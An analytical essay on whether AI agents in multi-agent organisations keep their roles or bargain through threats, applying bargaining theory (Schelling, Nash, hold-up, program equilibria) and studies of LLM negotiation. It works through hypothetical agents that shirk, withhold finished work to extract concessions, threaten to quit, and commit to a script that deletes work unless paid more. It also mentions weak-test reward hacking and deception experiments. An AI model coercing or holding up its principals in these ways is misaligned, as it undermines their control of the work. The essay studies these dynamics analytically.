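# Whether AI agents keep assigned roles or bargain through threats in multi-agent organisations

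## What it means for an AI agent to keep or leave its role

An AI organisation is a set of AI agents that hold standing or temporary roles and work towards a goal set by a person, a firm or another agent. The agents are usually large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text, and a developer has given them instructions, tools and permission to act. Companies use such organisations to write software, analyse data and serve customers. They divide work among agents for much the same reasons they divide it among employees, because several agents can work in parallel and each can specialise.

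Dividing work among AI agents also raises an old management problem. Employees sometimes neglect their duties, and some use their position to press for better terms. Evidence on whether AI agents do either is hard to interpret until we decide what counts as keeping a role, and what separates a threat from a mistake or an honest objection.

### A coordinator, a coder and a reviewer

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built a software team of AI agents. A project manager agent receives a document describing the product, splits the work into sub-tasks and assigns them to coding agents by ticket. The coders write in a shared codebase and then ask another coder for approval. That coder accepts the work or rejects it with comments.

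A smaller version of that team has three agents and works for a firm that wants a payment page on its website. The coordinator divides the work and assigns it. The specialist coder writes the payment module and tests for it. The reviewer reads the result and either accepts it or sends it back. Each agent's role consists of its tasks, permissions and reporting line. The coder, for example, may edit the files in one folder and use a fixed amount of computing time, and it reports to the coordinator. A principal is the person, firm or agent on whose behalf another agent acts, so the firm is the coordinator's principal and the coordinator is the coder's.

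A role is distinct from the system that fills it. Eric Drexler's "open agency" model divides large tasks among many bounded roles, and he notes that highly capable AI models could fill any or all of them. A coder and a reviewer may therefore be two copies of one model with different instructions. Whether they count as one agent or two depends on the level of aggregation, meaning the unit treated as a single agent.

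Promise Theory approaches roles through the promises each agent makes. Mark Burgess proposed it in 2004 for software agents that maintained computers in data centres, and *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to AI agents. Its first rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. The coder promises to deliver something, the coordinator promises to accept something, and only the overlap passes between them. If the coder promises a module and the coordinator expects a module with tests, the overlap is the module. Burgess calls a ticket that arrives without prior agreement an imposition, meaning an attempt to induce acceptance by force. He considers impositions generally ineffective because the receiver may not notice them or may have no reason to comply. The theory doesn't require agents to have a will in the ordinary sense, because by "intent"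 Burgess means the selection of one course of action among several.

On this view, even obedience is a kind of cooperation. *A static theory of promises* (2008) gives the example of soldiers, who can refuse orders, and treats subordination as keeping voluntary promises to subordinate oneself. *Program Promises* (2008) defines a role by the agents that make or use the same types of promise, and adds that an observer identifies roles from behaviour instead of designing them in advance.

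An agent keeps its role when its conduct stays within the tasks, permissions and reporting line that its principal assigned, and leaves it when it departs from them, whatever the cause. Comparing conduct with instructions is more useful than relying on either sense of "role" alone, because neither is enough to define a breach. If a role is whatever an agent regularly promises and does, a coder that stops writing tests has acquired a different role, and no agent can ever leave one. A firm that looks only at the instructions may believe that a role is in force although no agent has ever behaved accordingly.

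### Commitments, threats and changed terms

The vocabulary of threats comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) separates two parts of any negotiation. In the "efficiency" part the parties look for changes that benefit both, and in the "distributional" part more for one means less for the other. The coder is in the efficiency part when it proposes a simpler design that saves everyone time, and in the distributional part when it haggles for more computing time at the reviewer's expense.

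Schelling argues that in distributional bargaining, a party concedes because it thinks the other side will not. A party can therefore benefit from a commitment, which is a restriction on its own later choices that others can rely on. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he merely claims that he will go no higher, the seller can easily doubt him. But suppose he has made an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 and lose $5,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or refuse it. Schelling cautions that the seller may find the third party and pay for the buyer's release, so a commitment is firmer when the people who could undo it are harder to reach.

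A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after a refusal, or is bound to carry it out. The other side must also learn of it in time. A shopkeeper who announces that he will match a rival's price cut needs no commitment, because he would do so anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents has to bind itself in advance or change its own incentives, because the strike would hurt its own members and they would gain nothing by going through with it once the threat had failed.

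*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a discussion of Schelling's later book, points out that people have to keep a promise that succeeds but never have to carry out a threat that succeeds. If the coder's threats always succeeded, the AI organisation's logs would therefore contain demands and concessions but no sabotage, and an auditor who searched only for sabotage would miss the threats.

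Renegotiation means changing agreed terms after work under them has begun. It is often harmless, as when the coder discovers halfway through that the task is larger than it appeared from the ticket. It becomes hold-up when one side demands better terms because the other has already made an investment that it would lose by switching partners.

### Five explanations for one missing piece of work

Suppose the coder has not delivered the tests by the deadline. At least five kinds of conduct could explain this, and they call for different responses.

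| Conduct | What the coder does | What marks it out |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Misreads the ticket, or tries to write the tests and fails | A clearer ticket or more skill would cure it |
| Shirking | Could write the tests, but skips them where a check is unlikely | Effort rises with the chance of detection |
| Principled refusal | Declines because the tests would expose real customers' card details | An unrelated favour would not change the answer |
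| Permitted negotiation | Asks for two more hours and accepts the coordinator's decision | The role allows the request, and the coder does not punish a "no" |
| Threat to change terms | Holds back the finished tests until the coordinator waives the review | Delivery depends on a concession |

Error is the first explanation to rule out because it requires no motive. Burgess observes that agents can all act in good faith and still misunderstand one another, because each interprets a message in its own context. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the poor conduct in their AI organisations to the division of labour. Agents working on a narrow sub-problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task. Such an agent leaves its role, in the sense above, without pursuing a goal of its own.

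A coordinator needs more than one observation to tell error from shirking. If it sees only the finished module, it cannot tell whether the coder was unable to write the tests or did not try. It can test for shirking by varying how closely it checks the work and seeing whether the quality changes accordingly. Shirking also differs from misrepresentation before the work starts, such as when a coder claims a skill it lacks to get the assignment. Economists call the problem of hidden effort moral hazard and the problem of hidden traits adverse selection.

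Refusal and threat can look identical, since in both cases the coder withholds work. A refusal ends when the coordinator removes the objectionable part of the task, whereas a threat ends when the coordinator grants the coder something else it wants. The coder's wording is not a reliable way to tell them apart. Schelling noted that commitments usually have to rest on some principle to convince, so a negotiator who wants a concession has good reason to present the demand as a matter of principle. A useful check is to offer the concession but leave the objectionable part in place, because a coder that then does the work was using its objection to bargain.

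Whether an agent is negotiating or making a threat depends partly on how the firm has written its role. A coder that says "The tests will be late unless I get more time" is making a forecast if it is working as fast as it can, but a threat if it is slowing down on purpose. If the role doesn't cover requests for more time, the coordinator can't tell whether the request itself was a breach.

### Why expectations differ

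*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons both to expect AI agents to keep their roles and to doubt that they will. Economists have long attributed the limits on a firm's size to the cost of coordinating people and getting them to work. Most people dislike work to some degree, but an AI agent need not. Its designer can in principle choose a reward function, the score that training maximises, under which shirking brings no benefit. Firms of AI agents would then need no monitoring or enforcement, and might grow far larger than human ones.

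This is harder in practice than in principle. Hadfield and Koh note that machine learning produces systems whose goals nobody can observe directly, and that a designer cannot specify a reward for every situation. They compare the reward to an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not say what happens in every case. For example, a coding agent trained to make tests pass might learn to write weak tests. They also warn that AI agents could cheat in ways that people cannot detect, although other AI agents may be quicker to catch them.

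For errors, as opposed to shirking, they describe a model by Zhong (2025). Where the right action is known, the model ranks agents by the ratio of their chance of correcting an error to their chance of introducing a new one. The agents with the highest ratio should decide last, so putting a reviewer after a coder makes sense only if the reviewer has the higher ratio.

Drexler's open agency model gives another reason for confidence that depends less on any single agent's goals. Goals enter the system as prompts. Generative models propose several plans, separate critics compare them, and task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and budget. Monitoring then guides revisions. A coding agent given one bounded task has little opportunity to work over a long period to improve its position, and an independent reviewer can discard its work.

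However, the argument depends on Drexler's view that plain language models produce text on request and seek no goals. He concedes that such models can simulate characters who threaten their perceived enemies, and he regards agents built on LLMs as opaque and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI. Shen and colleagues' software team consists of such agents, with tools and a form of memory. Drexler's model is therefore better evidence for how one could design an AI organisation than for how existing ones behave.

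Burgess is less confident that roles hold. As designers loosen the constraints on machine agents, he writes, "agents may not stay in their roles". He imagines an agent that waits too long for a human's reply, judges the human unreliable, and goes elsewhere for the next step. His argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It also supports a prediction of departure more than one of bargaining, since the agent goes elsewhere without asking anyone for better terms.

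*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, January 2026), makes the fullest case for expecting conflict. It considers a supervisor that splits a task among sub-agents and combines their outputs. The sub-agents have private information because each has read material that the supervisor has not, the numerical parameters that drive its behaviour are hard to interpret, and its reasoning may be partly or wholly hidden. The supervisor could demand to see everything, but processing it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. If the sub-agents' goals also diverge from the supervisor's, the result is what economists call agency loss, a gap between the outcome that the principal (here, the supervisor) intended and the one it gets.

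A small example shows what they hope to gain from the economic theory. An employer cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of finding gold worth $2,000, and slack work gives a one-in-three chance. Without a find, the mine yields $500. Under a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from working hard, so the employer sets the wage at zero and can expect a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find gives the miner a reason to work hard even though the employer cannot observe the effort, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.

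The miner example is hard to apply to a coding agent. The bonus works because the miner values money, but people dispute what a coding agent values, if anything. Rauba and colleagues answer that developers train LLM agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of a self-interested maximiser fits them better than it fits people. Hadfield and Koh's account weakens that answer, because an optimised system may still lack stable preferences once it is in use, and they cite research that questions whether LLMs have them. Rauba and colleagues also address the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They reply that the internal computations would remain hard to interpret and the monitoring costly. This seems right, but it establishes only that agents would have private information. For evidence of divergent goals, they rely mainly on experiments in which models deceived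 or acted against people, and they describe the case of one LLM scheming against another as forward-looking. They also grant that the idea of a contract between LLMs is ill-defined. Their framework is best taken as a conditional account of what to expect when both private information and divergent goals are present. Observation is needed to establish whether a given coding agent has divergent goals.

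### What an agent needs before it can bargain

An agent may leave its role and still be unable to bargain. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the gains from agreement. It depends on each side's disagreement payoff, which is what that side would get if the talks failed. Comparing these payoffs makes sense only if the agent is pursuing something, can withhold something, and faces a counterpart that can concede.

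An agent pursues an outcome if its choices change systematically in ways that bring the outcome about. The outcome need not be selfish or lasting. A coder that only pursues getting its module through review already has reason to want more computing time and a more lenient reviewer. A coder that pursues no outcome has no reason to prefer one set of terms to another. Hadfield and Koh raise a related difficulty for deals inside the firm. They cite work by Haupt and colleagues in which agents trained by trial and error cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. But people also keep many agreements because they value future dealings (economists call these agreements relational contracts), and money lets them settle up flexibly. AI agents trained on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, have no obvious equivalent, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether designers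 should build one.

A threat to withhold something works only if the counterpart would miss it. The coder may hold a half-finished module or undocumented knowledge of the codebase, and the reviewer can withhold approval. In a second organisation that Shen and colleagues built, a consultancy whose agents exchanged emails, some agents refused to take part in a proposal. The others stopped emailing them and forwarded their contributions to agents that were still participating. The agents that refused had made no demands, but threatening to stop work would have given them little bargaining power because their colleagues could so easily bypass them. A reviewer is harder to bypass when the software requires its approval.

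Finally, the counterpart must have the authority to give what the agent demands. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the seller gains nothing by pressing him for more. Likewise, the coder gains nothing by pressing a coordinator that has a fixed budget and no permission to waive the review. The coder could still address its demand to the firm, but only if it has a way to reach someone there. In Shen and colleagues' software team, the coders could communicate with one another only through requests for approval and the replies to them. An approver could still make a demand this way, by attaching a comment when it rejects a piece of work.

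## How to work out who has bargaining power and whose threats are credible

How much an agent can gain by bargaining depends on what each side would have without a deal, and on whether the agent would carry out its threat. Economists use a bargaining solution to estimate the likely division of the gains. They test whether a threat is credible by backward induction, reasoning from the last decision back to the first. The two methods can give different answers about the same agent because they may make different assumptions about what happens after a refusal.

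### How two parties divide the gains

The mathematician John Nash published the standard bargaining solution in 1950. He took as given the payoffs that two parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement payoffs they would otherwise get. He required a reasonable division to leave no possible gain unused and to treat two parties in identical positions alike. The division also should not change if we express one party's payoff in different units, or if an option the parties would not have chosen disappears. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

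The rule is simple when the parties can divide the total freely. Let V be the total, and let C and S be the disagreement payoffs of the coordinator and the specialist. If the coordinator receives x, the specialist receives V − x, and the rule picks the x that maximises

(x − C) × (V − x − S).

The answer is x = C + (V − C − S)/2. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever agreement adds. Other details of the talks don't affect this split, because Nash's model gives the same solution for any two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point (Kibris 2008). The economist Rasmusen explains the even split intuitively by noting that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

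Suppose the payment module is worth 100 to the firm when finished, and the specialist is halfway through it. If the specialist leaves, the coordinator must spend 40 on a replacement to read the existing work and finish it. The coordinator's disagreement payoff is therefore 60, and the specialist's is 0. Agreement saves the 40, and splitting that equally gives the specialist 20 and the coordinator 80.

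Suppose the coordinator has made the specialist keep shared notes, so replacing it costs only 5. The coordinator's disagreement payoff rises to 95, so agreement adds only 5. The specialist gets 2.5, even though its skill and the value of its work haven't changed. Employers and unions prepare for strikes in a similar way. *Wage bargaining with time varying threats* gives the examples of a firm that stockpiles 30 days of inventory before a strike deadline and a union that arranges strike pay.

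Whether the 60 belongs in the formula depends on how the talks can end. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to the usual practice of treating an outside option (what a party could get by going elsewhere) as its disagreement payoff. They predicted that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would actually take it, and their experiment supported this prediction over the conventional one.

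Suppose that a deadlock leaves the module unfinished, so that neither side gets anything while they argue. Two equally patient parties would then split the 100 evenly, but the coordinator can keep 60 by replacing the specialist, so it would not accept 50. The specialist has to leave it 60 and gets 40. The specialist gets 20 instead if failed talks may end in replacement whether or not anyone chooses it, for instance because a time limit expires. Shared notes cut the specialist's share by seven-eighths in both cases, from 20 to 2.5 or from 40 to 5, so a firm can see the value of the notes without knowing which case applies.

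### How work in progress creates bargaining power

The specialist had no such power before it started. The coordinator could have given the ticket to another model at no extra cost, so it had no reason to pay a premium. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation. *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) explains his argument that competition tends to be more intense before the parties make specialised investments than afterwards. The investment can be knowledge. Employees learn on the job, and the firm benefits from that learning only while they stay. For a coding agent, the equivalent is what it has read of the codebase and which approaches it has tried.

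The standard example of hold-up is General Motors (GM) and its supplier of car bodies. Ellingsen and Miettinen recount that GM bought bodies from several firms before 1919. Demand for closed cars then required large new plants, and GM signed a ten-year contract with one supplier, Fisher Body. Fisher kept control over where it built, so the two companies had to negotiate over each new plant. GM wanted the plants next to its own, while Fisher sometimes preferred sites that also suited its other customers. After a tense dispute over one very large plant, GM took Fisher over in 1926.

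Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of why ownership matters when contracts are incomplete. Whoever controls an asset decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover, which changes what each side can do if talks fail. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a supplier without control rights has no credible threat and can't claim more than its original contract specifies, but a supplier that owns the asset and directs its own work can credibly threaten to pursue a project it prefers. In an AI organisation, the comparable asset is the half-finished module. A specialist that keeps the only copy in a private workspace is harder to replace than one that saves every change to the firm's repository.

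Taking control away from the specialist can also do harm. *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* explains that taking an asset from the seller makes it easier for the buyer to hold up the seller. Reviewing this literature in *Before Death Do Us Part*, Ganglmair (2008) explains that a party will invest too little if it expects to lose the return. For an AI organisation, the problem is most serious when the specialist belongs to another company, which may then spend less on adapting it to the coordinator's codebase.

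Competition is another remedy. Ellingsen and Miettinen show that a supplier facing a rival has less reason to haggle, because it may lose the whole trade by asking for more. In their model, the buyer sometimes pays part of a second supplier's entry costs for this reason, even when one supplier could do all the work. A coordinator could likewise keep a second specialist up to date on the module, though this would take extra computing time.

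Ownership does not remove every threat, because people can still leave. *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020) mentions that in 1934, eight years after GM took over their company, the Fisher brothers threatened to leave GM together, which William du Pont described as "almost a hold up". A firm that runs a model on its own computers can restart an agent that stops work, but this would help little if every copy of the model refused at once.

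### Would the specialist really quit?

In the example so far, the two sides had not agreed on a fee. Suppose instead that the coordinator has promised to pay the specialist 10 on completion, that this fee can change only if both sides agree, and that finishing the work costs the specialist nothing. Halfway through, the specialist demands 20 and threatens to quit.

Backward induction starts with the decision the specialist would face after a refusal. Finishing brings it 10 and quitting brings it 0, so it would finish. The coordinator can work this out, so it refuses and keeps 90 after paying the agreed fee, instead of giving in and keeping 80. The specialist therefore gains nothing by making the demand. The bare threat is empty, even though quitting would leave the coordinator with 60 instead of 90. Game theorists call a set of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, from every decision point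 onward, each player's plan is a best response to the others' plans.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) applies the same reasoning to its own bargaining agent, which never walks away from a negotiation because, in the games it plays, rejecting an offer and staying is never worse than leaving. An opponent that understood the rules of these games could ignore any threat by the agent to walk out.

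Macleod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, explain when parties change existing terms if switching partners is costly. A fixed price can then give efficient incentives to invest, and the parties renegotiate it only occasionally, possibly by small amounts. The old price stands until one side would do better by leaving, and only that side can then force a change.

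In the example, the specialist prefers any positive fee to quitting, and the coordinator prefers any fee below 40 to hiring a replacement. The fee of 10 lies inside that range, so neither side can credibly threaten to leave. If another coordinator offers 15, the specialist's threat to quit becomes credible, and the fee rises to 15, which is enough to keep the specialist. If shared notes cut the cost of replacement to 5, the coordinator can credibly threaten to replace the specialist, provided it may do so without paying the fee, and the fee falls from 10 to 5.

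The two calculations differ because they assume different consequences of a refusal. The split that gave the specialist 20 assumed that the parties would separate with 60 and 0. With a fee in force, a refusal leaves them with 90 and 10, which add up to 100. If we use those figures as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, nothing remains to divide, and the specialist gets 10 by that method too.

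Small changes to the terms can make a threat to quit credible. If the remaining work would cost the specialist 12 and the fee for finishing is 10, the specialist is better off quitting. If the coordinator has paid the fee in advance and cannot recover it, the specialist loses nothing by quitting. An exit penalty in the contract can make the threat less credible by making quitting more expensive.

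One party may have a right to leave that the other lacks. Ganglmair gives the example of a chef who orders clams from a fisherman every week at a fixed price. The fisherman would break the contract if he stopped delivering, so he can't credibly threaten to leave. The chef can make that threat if a defective delivery entitles her to end the contract, as it may. A coordinator that is allowed to dismiss a specialist after one failed test can make the same kind of threat.

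For human firms, the law settles much of what happens after a refusal. Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, write that the remedies for breach largely determine the structure of any renegotiation. They add that two unincorporated divisions of one company can't sue each other, so the company has to resolve their disputes. AI agents inside a firm are in a similar position. An agreed fee or allowance of computing time holds only if the firm's own rules and software enforce it. If a coordinator can rewrite the specialist's terms at will, their agreement isn't binding, and the calculation with a fee in force doesn't apply.

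### What can make an empty threat credible

Reputation can give a party a reason to carry out a threat that leaves it worse off today. Suppose the specialist expects a long series of similar tasks, and that quitting once would persuade coordinators to pay it 20 instead of 10 from then on. It loses 10 now by quitting and gains 10 on every later task. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight it puts on a payoff one task later compared with the same payoff now. The later gains are worth 10δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the loss if δ is above one half. But coordinators have to recognise the specialist when they meet it again, so an instance that ends with its task and leaves no record cannot benefit. If the final task is known in advance, the specialist has no reputation left to protect in that task, so its threat there is not credible, and the same reasoning then undermines the threat in the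 task before. The threat can remain credible if coordinators are unsure what the specialist wants.

An irreversible commitment can make a threat credible within a single task. The specialist could set up a script that deletes its unsaved work at noon unless the fee has gone up, and give up its own power to stop the script. The coordinator is left with 60 if it refuses, so it does better to pay any fee below 40. The specialist can therefore get almost all of the 40 that agreement adds, instead of the 20 it would get from an equal split. The commitment fails if the coordinator doesn't know about the script, has a backup, or has already bound itself to refuse. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they lose all the gains from agreement. Ellingsen and Miettinen's account of haggling, which builds on earlier work about such conflicting commitments, allows talks to fail even when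 both sides know all the payoffs.

A principal can also make a threat credible by delegating to a representative who is less desperate than it is to reach agreement. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Schelling and cite Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), who apply it to price competition between firms. Suppose the company that supplies the specialist gives it a reward function under which accepting less than 30 is worse than quitting. The specialist would then prefer to quit if offered less, so its threat passes the test of backward induction, even though its owner would have accepted 10. A principal that uses a human representative is limited to the preferences that people have or that a salary can induce, but the designer of an AI agent has, at least in theory, a much freer choice.

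Unlike people, software agents can read each other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called the resulting stable outcomes program equilibria. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents must each decide, once, whether to share their notes. If both share, each gets 3, and if both withhold, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Withholding is better whatever the other agent does, so two agents that can't read each other's code both withhold and get 1 each.

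Now each side submits a program that shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. Two such programs share, and each side gets 3. A side that submits anything else faces a program that withholds, so it gets at most 1. Neither side gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. The same technique can support a threat. A specialist's program might finish the module if the coordinator's program pays 30 and quit if it does not, and the coordinator could verify this by reading the specialist's program.

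This is hard to apply to language models, whose goals nobody can observe directly. Even a counterpart that could read every parameter would not know whether the agent would quit. It could learn more from the ordinary code around the model, such as a script that releases a payment or deletes a file, because that code does the same thing each time. In other work that Hadfield and Koh describe, each agent acts on a simulation of what the other will do instead of reading its code, so the commitment is only as reliable as the simulation.

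### When both principals choose tough agents

If one principal can gain by giving its agent stubborn preferences, its opponent can do the same. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this as a preference selection game, in which people first choose their AI agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain over the surplus. They warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which the surplus disappears, but they do not work out a model.

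In a simple example, two principals have 100 to divide, and each chooses either a flexible agent or a tough one that rejects any share below 80.

| | Other side's agent is flexible | Other side's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is flexible** | 50 each | 20 for own side, 80 for the other |
| **Own agent is tough** | 80 for own side, 20 for the other | 0 each |

Each principal does best by choosing the type of agent, tough or flexible, that the other has not chosen. If the principals choose at the same time and cannot coordinate, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks a tough agent with probability 0.6. Both options then have an expected payoff of 32, so neither principal has a reason to change. In 36 per cent of cases both agents are tough and the talks fail. On average the principals share 64 of the available 100, and each would be better off if both had chosen flexible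 agents. The danger is smaller when one principal can see the other's choice first, because it would respond to a tough agent by choosing a flexible one and accepting 20. Principals would then compete to choose first. Some proposals, such as surrogate goals, instead give agents preferences that make threats less harmful.

### Whether these models fit language-model agents

The specialist in the example values its fee. A language-model agent draws no wage, so something else would have to take the fee's place. If training has given the agent a tendency to complete its tasks, it gives up that completion by quitting, so its threat to quit is empty even though it isn't paid. An agent that tends to acquire computing time might trade completion for more of it. But an agent that refuses 15 in one conversation and accepts 10 in the next has no settled disagreement payoff, and we can't use the formulas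 to predict what it will do. The evidence on whether models have stable preferences is mixed. Some research questions it, but Hadfield and Koh also cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that current models behave consistently with expected utility maximisation, which means choosing as if they weighed the value of each outcome by its probability. An auditor can look for relevant preferences in an agent by changing the cost of replacing it in a test and seeing whether its demands change.

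The theory is more likely to fit when an agent negotiates for someone else, because the principal's instructions set the payoffs. The agent's skill is still uncertain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small models and people bargained over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. When the parties could exchange only offers, every model acting as buyer opened at the bottom of the range, and one model gave way early with almost no resistance. People reliably settled near the midpoint.

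*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who could resell at 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and could add messages, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The prompts gave the payoff formulas but no advice on strategy. The researchers calculated the equilibrium, meaning what perfectly rational parties would do, and compared the models with it.

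The main design paired each model with itself in 2,160 negotiations. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of them and captured 95.4 per cent of the maximum joint profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the benchmark. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor that reduced its payoff with every round. After this discount, the models kept 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 per cent in the benchmark. Models in the cheapest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of cases, despite instructions to reject them, while models in the strongest tier never did.

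The discount factor is also the main source of bargaining power in this setting. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how it determines the split when parties alternate offers and both know all the payoffs. Each side accepts an offer that is worth as much to it as waiting a round to make its own. A party with a lower discount factor is in a weaker position because it loses more by waiting. If the first proposer has discount factor a and the other side has b, solving the two sides' conditions gives the proposer a share of (1 − b)/(1 − ab). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the proposer gets about 94 per cent. With the factors swapped, it gets about 16 per cent.

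Liang and Xu's models followed this pattern, but far less strongly than the benchmark. When the buyer was impatient (0.4) and the seller patient (0.9), the benchmark gave the buyer about 13 per cent of the gains, and the models gave it 40.2 per cent. With the positions reversed, the benchmark gave the buyer about 91 per cent and the models 70.9 per cent. In these extreme cases, all nine models reached deals closer to an even split than the benchmark's. An auditor who used equilibrium theory to predict the deals would usually have been right about which side got more, but would have overestimated its share. The four design factors explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and prompted patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. The unexplained variation includes chance and differences between providers.

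Those differences were large. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of training produced these differences. Greater capability helped among models from the same provider. GPT-5.2 conceded 35.2 per cent of the gains when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini conceded 52.3 per cent when the two swapped roles. The stronger seller held out 0.43 rounds longer on average. Capability did not determine the split between models from different providers, as Alibaba's flagship kept only 27.3 per cent when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Liang and Xu expect such rankings to change as providers update their models.

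Holding out is a mild form of pressure, and the experiment provides little evidence about stronger threats. Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero so that the credibility of walking out would not affect the results. No agent had another customer, and none held half-finished work. The models also showed only a partial grasp of strategy. High-demand buyers can gain by posing as low-demand ones, and they did so more often than low-demand buyers did. But they posed least often when they were impatient, which is when they would do so most often in equilibrium.

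The study also tested part of the preference selection game, since a principal can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, whether or not it is the true one. Liang and Xu varied one agent's stated discount factor and held the other's at 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if the prompt understated it, but all nine did best as sellers with the true value. When the seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. Choosing an agent's preferences therefore raised earnings in some cases, although the best choice was not always the tougher one. Each agent knew the other's stated discount factor, which is rarely the case in business. Liang and Xu left to future work the case in which both principals choose at once, which is where the destruction of surplus that Hadfield and Koh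 fear would arise. In 1,440 negotiations between different companies' flagship models, every pair reached a deal.

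## How the answer changes with the level of aggregation

In the payment example, the specialist's bargaining power depended on how easily the coordinator could replace it. This reasoning assumes that the replacement would be willing to do the work. If the replacement is another copy of the same model with the same instructions, it may stop at the same point for the same reason. To judge its own bargaining position, the coordinator then has to know what every copy would do, not just one.

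### From one instance to the whole organisation

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation and files. All copies of a model use the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. A team is a group of instances with different roles within the organisation.

| Unit | Who can commit it | What replacing it involves | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
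| One instance | The instance itself, until its task ends | Starting another copy and giving it the notes | Unsaved work and what it has read |
| All copies of a model | The developer, through training | Moving to another model | All the work that the firm gives to that model |
| A team | Its coordinator, if it controls the members' work | Building a new team and its routines | A finished product |
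| The organisation | The firm that owns it, through contracts | Finding another supplier | Service to customers |

Burgess's rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another applies even to copies of the same model, so one instance can't commit the others. A developer can commit every copy at once by training a disposition into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse work on weapons.

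Replacement also differs between the first two rows. A firm with 100 human programmers can dismiss one who keeps submitting unreviewed code and lose about 1 per cent of its programmers. If 100 copies of one model do the programming and the fault is in the weights, restarting one copy does not fix it. The firm has to change the model or its instructions for all 100.

Suppose moving the half-finished payment module to another company's model would cost 70, because the firm must rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests. If only one instance refuses, the coordinator can spend 40 on a fresh copy, and Nash's formula gives the specialist 20. If every copy refuses, the coordinator's disagreement payoff falls from 60 to 30 and the specialist's side gets 35. It is less clear who would collect the 35, since a concession to one copy ends the dispute only if the others accept the same terms. The coordinator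 may also be a copy of the model that refuses, in which case someone at the firm has to negotiate.

### Why copies act alike without communicating

Copies of a language model have the same weights, so when they receive the same text, they assign essentially the same probabilities to what comes next. Their conduct therefore differs mainly through random draws. Suppose a model's weights lead it to object to a particular tenth of tasks. If a firm gives each task to three copies, all three will object to that same tenth. Three models that each objected to a tenth of tasks independently would all object to only one task in a thousand.

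Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured something similar for errors. Their models observed teammates and inferred hidden facts about them, such as which convention a player was following in the cooperative card game Hanabi. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32 per cent of the teammates it had evidence about, and Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11 per cent. The chance that three observers running the same model all misread a teammate fell much less, from 16 to 9 per cent. If the errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4 and 0.15 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, but its copies shared most of them.

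The experiment measured misreadings, not refusals or threats. Refusals come from the same weights as misreadings, so they are plausibly correlated too, though the correlation could be much stronger or weaker.

Whether correlated refusals hurt the firm depends on whether one agent can do the job alone or the job needs several. Beaumaster and Schrater give the arithmetic for two beliefs that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and it also applies to two agents that each refuse 20 per cent of the time. If either agent could do the job alone, independent refusals stop the work 4 per cent of the time and perfectly correlated refusals stop it 20 per cent of the time. If the job needs both agents, independent refusals stop it 36 per cent of the time and perfectly correlated refusals stop it 20 per cent of the time. Running several copies as backups therefore gives little protection against a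 refusal that they share.

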